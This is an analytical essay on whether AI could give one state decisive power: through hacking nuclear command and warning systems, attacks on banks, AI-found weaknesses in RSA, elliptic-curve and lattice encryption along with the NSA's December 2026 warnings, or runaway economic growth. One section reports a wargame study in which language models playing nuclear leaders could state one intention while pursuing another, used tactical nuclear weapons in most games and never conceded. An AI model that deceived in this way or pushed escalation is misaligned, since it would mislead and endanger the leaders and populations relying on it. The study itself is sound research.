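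In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, fearing that attackers with AI would move faster than administrators could install the fixes. Five days after the release, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real ones. The episode, which became known as PHP2Shell, is mildly reassuring about how quickly new flaws lead to mass attacks. But it is hard to say how much the emergency response helped, and few organisations could repeat that response every week.

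### Cutting off the order to launch

Nuclear command and control has three stages: warning of an attack, the leaders' decision, and transmission of a genuine order to the crews who fire the weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for this work, and many other military networks feed into them.

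A hacker could interfere at any of these stages. Blocking an order might prevent retaliation, while corrupting the warning might hide a real attack or falsely indicate one. Even without a hacker, there is a danger that leaders come to rely on AI for the decision itself.

A small fault can cut launch crews off from many nuclear weapons at once. In October 2010, crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based force, for most of an hour because of a badly fitted circuit card. Someone who understood the weakness might have caused the same failure on purpose. However, the Air Force said that crews in an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles, and the fault did not affect the rest of the land-based force, the bombers or the submarines.

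Nobody outside a few governments knows how hard these networks would be to break into. The most sensitive ones are air-gapped, meaning not connected to the internet, so a hacker abroad cannot reach them directly. Some of the equipment is also very old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending launch messages until 2019, and few outsiders have a copy of such a machine to study.

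But air-gapped computers need spare parts, software updates and staff, any of which can introduce malicious code. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection. Old software is not much safer, since Mythos Preview found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a state with enough compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) could train specialised systems to find flaws on demand in a target's specific software. The state would still need spies to obtain that software, perhaps from a bribed employee or a careless supplier, but AI would let it make much more use of what they obtained.

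Redundancy is probably the better defence. Suppose an order can travel by five independent routes, such as cables, satellites and several kinds of radio, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the order gets through about four times in ten. This calculation holds only if the routes really are independent. If all five use the same component to check that an order is genuine, one flaw in it could stop them all.

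Even a total blackout would leave every missile, bomber and submarine intact, and the victim could retaliate once engineers restored contact. To gain a lasting advantage, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons during the outage, with all the difficulties of a disarming strike. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent, so if an outage lasted as long as the one in 2010, the attacker would have to launch almost immediately. If the outage ended early, the victim would see the missiles coming and could fire back.

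The attacker also could not be sure that its access still worked. A routine update or a replaced part can remove a hacker's access even if the defenders never knew about it, and a full rehearsal would risk exposing it.

Some nuclear forces can retaliate without contact with their government. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Cutting the radio link to such a submarine would not disarm it, and might lead its commander to open the letter. The "dead hand" systems that Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to build would make an outage even more dangerous, because lost contact with the leadership could help trigger a launch.

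Hacking is therefore more useful as part of a disarming strike than as a substitute for one. Delaying the victim's launch orders by even an hour would prevent it from launching on warning and give the attacker time to destroy silos and parked launchers. Hacking would help most against a small nuclear power with few submarines and few ways to send orders to its forces.

### Corrupting the warning

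A hacker who hid a real attack from the victim's sensors would gain the same advantage as one who blocked the order to respond. The hacker would have to deceive satellites and ground radars at the same time, and the deception would end when the first warheads exploded. Any submarine that survived could then fire back.

Faking a warning of attack might be easier than disabling nuclear command, but it is hard to see what the hacker's government would gain. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack. A state that caused a similar alarm would risk retaliation for an attack it had not made. A terrorist group might want that, but a government seeking to dominate its rival would not.

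Shanahan worries more about unintended errors. AI already helps armed forces sort images and intelligence reports, and a mistake in one system can pass into others until it reaches a president as an apparently well-supported finding. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, which researchers call automation bias. In a launch-on-warning scenario, leaders may have only minutes, with no time to ask which parts of a briefing came from AI. An enemy could worsen the problem with faked recordings of a leader's voice or a flood of false reports.

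### Leaving the decision to AI

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. He thought it almost certain that AI would be used indirectly, through neighbouring intelligence and planning systems.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI might behave if it did make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and act on another, choosing from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, even when it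 was losing, and threats more often made the opponent escalate than back down.

We cannot infer from these numbers how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the players faced no real casualties, and listing nuclear strikes as an option may encourage a player to try them. Governments also have advisers, generals and allies who can object, whereas each model in the games decided alone. The results also depended on the rules, since GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive under a deadline. This may be the most useful finding for real policy, because a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline could give different advice to a president with ten minutes to decide.

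Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States told the United Nations that humans would control all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. None of these promises is binding. Shanahan notes that a draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

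The word "informing" matters because a promise to keep humans in charge of launches doesn't cover the information they act on. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making while humans kept authority over it. A president could follow that policy and still order a launch because an AI system had misread a radar track. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. Disclosure would at least tell leaders which claims to question, though they might not have time to do so.

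### Banks, payments and markets

Financial systems are easier to reach than nuclear ones. Banks have to deal with customers, traders and one another all day, so they cannot cut themselves off from outside networks. Many also rely on the same few technology suppliers.

The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He called this the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt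 several institutions at once, or a supplier on which they all depend. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, highlights the letter's concern about market confidence, which an attack could damage well beyond the firms it hit.

Bailey also wanted firms to be able to recover quickly, and asked governments to support the safe release of AI models. In its press release, the Financial Stability Board (2026) separately warns that heavy borrowing in bond and share markets, combined with high prices and optimism about AI, could make a market fall much worse. The board does not link the two warnings, but a large cyberattack could plausibly start such a fall.

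The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, takes a slightly more balanced view. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, calls frontier models a "game changer" because they reduce the skill, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack. He also expects the models to help banks find flaws, detect intruders and respond faster.

Corrupted records could keep a bank closed for much longer than a simple outage would. When a payment network goes down, customers cannot use their money until it returns, but the money is still theirs. If an attacker quietly alters records of who owns what, the bank has to work out which records it can trust, and its backups may contain the same false entries. The corruption could also frighten customers of banks that nobody had attacked.

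### Whether disruption gives power over a rival

The authorities who issued these warnings are concerned with financial stability, and none of them warns that a hacker could make a major state obey. An attack could do enormous harm without gaining the attacker anything. To coerce a government, an attacker must threaten something worse than the concession it demands, and the government must believe both that the attacker can carry out the threat and that giving in will end it.

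Hacking is hard to use as a threat. A state can parade a missile without making it less effective, but if it proves that it can enter a rival's payment system, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. Without proof, the rival may assume the state is bluffing. An AI system that could find new flaws faster than the rival repaired them would ease this problem, because the attacker could demonstrate one flaw and keep others in reserve.

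Recovery also limits what an attacker can demand. American stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, wiped computers across Ukraine and spread around the world, but Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network of about 45,000 computers in around ten days.

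These cases are an imperfect guide. NotPetya struck once, but an AI system might attack again each time the victim recovered. A country whose wages, food deliveries and electricity all failed for a month would also be in far worse trouble than one whose stock exchange closed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

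An attack that severe would also bring the greatest risk of retaliation. The victim could respond with its own hackers, or with missiles if it knew who was responsible. In 2018 the United States said it might consider nuclear retaliation for extreme non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure. It might never do so over a banking crisis, but an attacker could not be sure of that. For much the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues class a cyberweapon of this kind as only "subnuclear dominance".

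An attack may harm the attacker's own country. NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. A financial panic is even harder to confine, because banks and investors in the attacking country hold foreign assets and depend on foreign customers. This risk would restrain China or the United States more than North Korea, which has little to lose in world markets.

A country leading in AI might use its models to repair its own systems before attacking, while keeping the flaws in its rival's systems secret. This could work for software that only one country uses, but both sides share much important software. If American researchers repair a flaw in the Linux operating system, the fix is available in China as well, and if they keep the flaw secret to exploit it, American servers stay vulnerable. The leading country could install secret fixes on its most important government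 machines, but it could hardly do so at every bank and power station without word getting out.

### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

A lead in hacking tools may not last long. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by six to ten months in hacking during most of 2025. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December an open model had matched them. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model equalled a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported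 that each successful attack cost about $42.

A gap of a few months can still matter. A company that had tested the Zero Energy network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network was safe, but the next generation of models from GPT-5.6 Sol's developer broke in every time. A state that tests its defences with last year's AI may make the same mistake.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders once both have similar models (post described in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attack either works or fails, so an AI system can keep trying and learn from each result. Defence has no such clear test, and it happens on live systems. A bad patch can shut down a business just as a hacker can, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility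 for it. Chismon concludes that organisations cannot yet rely on AI to defend them automatically.

Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Yet in a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. In Gordon Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Hendrycks explains that operators of power plants and water systems often go years without updating software because an update might cause other failures. He considers this weakness very difficult to fix.

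The defenders' main advantage is that a repair is permanent and can protect everyone who installs it. A software company can also search its own code for flaws before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. Anthropic expects this to give defenders a lasting advantage eventually, and some of the necessary work is under way. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

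Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. In early November, British officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools were noisy enough for defenders to spot easily. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the centre's view that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the incidents it had seen. The centre also warned that future tools might be quieter.

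For now, AI probably favours attackers overall, but not against every target. A browser maker that can send a fix to every user overnight may well become safer, but a water company with twenty-year-old control software and no spare staff will probably become less safe, even if it has the same AI as its attackers.

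## Whether AI could break encryption

Hackers usually get around encryption instead of breaking it. They exploit a software flaw to read data before a program encrypts it or after the program decrypts it, and the developer can then fix the flaw. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is more serious, because it affects every program that uses that mathematics, however carefully the programmers worked. In 2026 AI companies found such weaknesses and reported them to the US government.

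### Why encryption might be breakable

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The system is secure only because calculating the private key from the public one would take far too long.

RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, still protects much of the internet. To break it, an attacker would have to split a large number into its prime factors. Suppose someone picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. To send this person the number 4, a sender raises 4 to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 55 and transmits the remainder, 9. The recipient raises 9 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The private key is 27 because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided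 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), so anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can find it. Real keys use products more than 600 digits long.

Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which need much shorter keys. A user starts from a fixed point on a curve, makes a secret number of jumps and publishes the point where they end. Someone who knows the number can find the endpoint quickly, but nobody has published a quick way to find the number from the endpoint. On a 256-bit curve, the most common size, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

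The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. Their failure to find a fast method is good evidence that factoring is hard, but nobody has proved it. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a system would also solve an underlying mathematical problem. How hard that problem is is still unknown.

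A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has built one. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The standards include ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared secret key, and ML-DSA, for signing data.

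### What a secret break would be worth

A government that could secretly calculate private keys could read messages as they crossed the internet, as well as those it had recorded years earlier. It could also forge digital signatures, which computers check to confirm who sent a message or wrote a program. With a forged signature, malicious code could pass for an official software update.

As with a software flaw, most of these powers disappear once the victims know about them, because the victims can switch to different encryption. The codebreaker therefore has to be careful about acting on what it learns. But switching doesn't protect old messages that somebody else has already copied.

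The best-known example is Enigma, the cipher machine that the German armed forces used in the Second World War. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France shortly before the war. Germany kept using the machine until 1945, and British codebreakers used the messages they decrypted to steer convoys away from submarines. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked with them, estimated that their work shortened the war by at least two years, though nobody can test this.

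Even this success had limits. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could not read the submarines' messages for about ten months. To hide their codebreaking, the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a ship they already knew about, so that the Germans would blame the plane when the ship sank. In 1941 the British commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German invasion and still lost the island. The German army kept its plans for the 1944 Ardennes offensive off the radio and took the Allies by surprise.

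Enigma is also an imperfect precedent, because Britain did not use it for its own secrets. Today American banks, Chinese phones and European governments rely on many of the same public encryption standards. A government that keeps quiet about a weakness in one of them leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the answers. With n answers to choose, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI found a method whose time grows more slowly, and Anthropic soon published its own refutation.

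This matters for encryption because an attacker can rewrite breaking a cipher as a 3-SAT puzzle. But even if the time needed to solve the puzzle grows slower than exponentially, it can still grow too quickly for the attack to be practical. Mathematicians have had subexponential methods for factoring for decades, and RSA's users have coped by choosing longer keys. The puzzle also has far more unknowns than the cipher's key has digits, which may cancel the gain. And the refutation applies as puzzles grow without limit, so the new method may not be faster at the sizes real ciphers use.

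The refutation did remove a reason for confidence, since many arguments that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. Researchers have already used the refutation to design "slightly subexponential" attacks on some post-quantum systems, according to a footnote in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of experts. CIRG still recommends moving to the post-quantum standards.

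Rumours then spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes and the method were practical, public-key encryption could not work. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but a proof of that would not show that any particular cipher is safe.

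### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes lattice cryptography as hiding a secret in a grid that is easy to navigate with the key and very hard to navigate without it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient but also give an attacker something to exploit.

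An unreleased Anthropic model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit those patterns. For some of these lattices, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, where n is the size of each repeating component. With base-2 logarithms, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises that figure from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An exponential attack taking 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

These figures show only how fast the required computation grows, and the actual amount is far larger. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Bellovin remarks that the attacker would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. The standards fix n at 256 and increase security by adding components, so the new attack's advantage at large n does not apply directly to them.

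CIRG therefore judged that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, though it expects improvements soon. The panel advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break every one. It also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

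The rest of Anthropic's results were mostly reassuring. Its researchers found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and some of their findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes comfort that AI companies are examining the new standards and that this is the best attack they have found. But a model's failure to find an attack is weaker evidence of security than centuries of work on factoring, and a better model could succeed next year. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was at first surprised that anyone would respond to AI by adopting newer, less studied encryption.

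### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects America's classified networks, warned that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some encryption already in use. That day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice to upgrade.

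Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*, reports that the agencies did not identify the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public. British officials then confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to an article in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

The NSA told the people who run and supply classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, starting with a list of the encryption each system uses. They should remove methods the agency has not approved. Where they cannot yet upgrade, they may use stronger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. New systems should let operators replace algorithms quickly.

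*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes deadlines that President Trump had already set in June. The most important federal systems must adopt post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and agencies must finish the whole migration by 2035. Google had recommended finishing by 2029. NIST now plans a faster timetable for retiring older encryption.

Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, tried to identify the weakness from the NSA's instructions. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but still allowed RSA as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and large RSA keys, so the agency might have written the same list without any new attack. Schneier later heard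 from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common curves, was broken.

Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack is faster than its designers intended, even if the attack is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a serious break, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. Outsiders who hear that a system has been broken therefore cannot tell whether the attack is practical until someone publishes the number of steps.

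In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story, disclosing that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute.

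### Whether a break would give decisive power

A decisive advantage would require one party to be the only one able to break encryption for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, and Google told officials it was also making progress, though less. None of them could have assumed it was the only one. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Schneier expects open-weight models to catch up within months too.

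Codebreakers used to be able to keep their discoveries secret for longer. The NSA and IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful codebreaking technique, in the 1970s, but academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990. If several AI systems can now find the same weakness in the same year, secretly breaking a cipher may be worth much less than breaking Enigma was.

The companies also reported their discoveries instead of exploiting them, and replacement standards were ready. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that most connections from human users to its network already used post-quantum encryption. A government that had counted on reading everyone's traffic would have lost access to part of it within a year or two.

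However, this is the most favourable case. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who say that many organisations take several years to replace their encryption. Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be changed during its lifetime. Signatures are harder to replace than keys, because every device that checks a signature has to accept the new kind. An AI that found weaknesses faster than organisations could replace their encryption, and found them in the new standards too, would give its holder a much longer advantage.

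Messages sent before the migration remain at risk even if it succeeds. Suppose a government needs its messages to stay secret for 25 years, takes five years to upgrade, and faces a rival that will be able to break the old encryption in ten. The rival can read a message sent today 15 years too early, and one sent just before the upgrade 20 years too early. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and upgrading a network does not protect the copies they hold, as TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) points out. Bellovin observes that some of the NSA's secrets must last 75 years or more, but that he has little need to keep his shopping history private for that long.

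Stolen secrets could do great damage by exposing spies or revealing how far a rival would go in a crisis. Maintenance and supply records might help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. But the attacker would still have to destroy the launchers, and the victim could probably still order retaliation.

Armed forces do not have to rely on public-key encryption for such an order, because they can deliver secret keys by courier in advance. AI might find weaknesses in the ciphers that use those keys, but no computer can break a one-time pad, in which the sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long and never reused. An intercepted five-letter word could decrypt to any five-letter word, depending on the key, and nothing in the message shows which is right. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that such a message is unreadable without the key. As with Fearon's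 private coin toss, an AI would lack the information it needs. One-time pads are far too cumbersome for the internet, but they are practical for a launch order because it is short.

Breaking encryption therefore looks more like a major intelligence success than a route to domination. It could still help with a disarming strike, and a country with weak communications security would be more vulnerable than one that had prepared.

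### Who held the knowledge

The companies knew first, as far as the public record shows. They chose what to test and reported what they found, then consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. A less scrupulous finder could instead have sold the discovery or used it to steal cryptocurrency. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and its price fell sharply on the warnings alone.

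Outside experts played a much larger part in the lattice results than in the more urgent discovery of weaknesses in current encryption. Anthropic gave the lattice results to several cryptographers two weeks before publication, and their panel published an assessment that anyone can check. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of the weaknesses in current encryption. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that he understands the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. He adds that a statement from NIST, which sets civilian standards, did not seem to address the undisclosed findings.

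That leaves the NSA as the main official source, and its two missions conflict. The agency wants Americans to have strong encryption and foreigners to have encryption it can break, but both groups use the same standards. When IBM designed a national encryption standard in the 1970s, the NSA helped strengthen it against differential cryptanalysis but also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. In 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

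The NSA may already have known about the latest weakness. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the agency dropped P-256 from its list for top-secret information in 2015. He suspects that it kept an attack secret for surveillance and disclosed it only when AI could rediscover it. This is speculation. The NSA said at the time that it was preparing for quantum computers, and wanting larger safety margins would also explain the change. As Soghoian says, only people with access to classified information can settle the matter.

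### Secrecy or publication

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods because a published attack would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need years to replace what it breaks. Officials also fear that China could steal the research and finish it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on codebreaking at the NSA's request. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

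Critics reply that a pause stops only those who obey it. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this view in their joint statement. People trust encryption because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a pause also delays the tests that the new standards need. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

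Secrecy also makes systems harder to defend. An engineer who does not know which algorithm is weak, or by how much, cannot decide what to replace first. The finders had briefed Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but Valsorda and Bellovin saw no sign of a new attack on RSA. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush the upgrade and cause new failures.

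Publishing the names of the weak algorithms and a rough cost of attack, but not the method, would address many of these objections. It would tell rivals where to look, but they have probably started looking already, because Valsorda published his conclusion about 256-bit curves on the day of the NSA's warning. The method could stay secret until the most important systems have switched to stronger algorithms. It would be hard to choose who decides when to release it, because an agency that reads foreign messages has a reason to wait longer than the public would want.

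## Whether AI could let one country outgrow the rest

A country might come to dominate by producing far more than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Its advantage would come less suddenly than one gained from a disarming strike or a secretly broken cipher. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that whichever of the United States or China leads in AI could probably come to dominate this way, but only with a great effort to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this view tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

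### From copied workers to factories that build factories

A shortage of workers has always limited how fast an economy can grow, because trained adults can't be manufactured the way machines can. AGI would end that shortage for office work, because anyone with enough chips could run another copy of a good AI worker. If the copies did AI research, they could start an intelligence explosion, because better software would let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones.

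Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three versions of this process in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only the programs that run on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion it builds the factories that make them too. A software explosion could happen quickly inside one company, because new programs need no construction. A full-stack explosion would start more slowly but could go further. It would also need suppliers in many countries, so one country would find it harder to keep the gains.

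Robots would extend the process to the rest of industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machinery, and that the machinery would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor paid at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, but even if those costs halved the saving, the robot would pay for itself in three months.

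To estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show roughly how much steel, power and equipment it takes to make more of each. Binder finds that with 2017 production methods and robots in place of workers, output could double about once a year, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

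These speeds apply only once the robots and automated factories exist. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the change into phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Binder's calculation doesn't support anything that fast, because it assumes no new technology beyond AGI.

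### What a head start is worth

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, starts growing at 30 percent a year while everyone else grows at 3 percent. The other countries' combined output is three times as large at the start, but the ratio of the leader's output to theirs grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. Its output matches theirs after about 4.7 years. If it grew at 10 percent, this would take about 17 years.

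If the other countries adopt the same technology one year later and also grow at 30 percent, the leader's output relative to theirs rises about 1.26-fold in that year and then stops rising. Its share of world output goes from 25 to about 30 percent and stays there, however long the boom lasts.

The table gives the leader's final share for other growth rates and delays, assuming the rest grow at 3 percent until they match the leader's growth rate.

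| Leader's growth rate | Others follow after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 26% | 28% | 32% |
| 30% a year | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| 100% a year | 39% | 56% | 90% |

A country that grows at 10 percent with a five-year head start ends up with a larger share of world output than one that grows at 30 percent with a one-year head start. The delay before others follow therefore matters more than the leader's peak growth rate, unless growth is extremely fast. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, even a two-year head start would give the leader more than half of world output.

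### Why the gap might keep widening

Forethought's main argument is that growth rates would keep rising once countries can turn output into labour by building chips and robots, because a larger economy could then add to its workforce faster. Forethought illustrates this with a model in which each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If one country starts with twice the output of another, and they initially grow at 2 percent and 1 percent a year, the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years and eleven times after 45.

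This model leaves out trade. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like a single large economy, and a group with 75 percent of world output would outgrow a country with 25 percent. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

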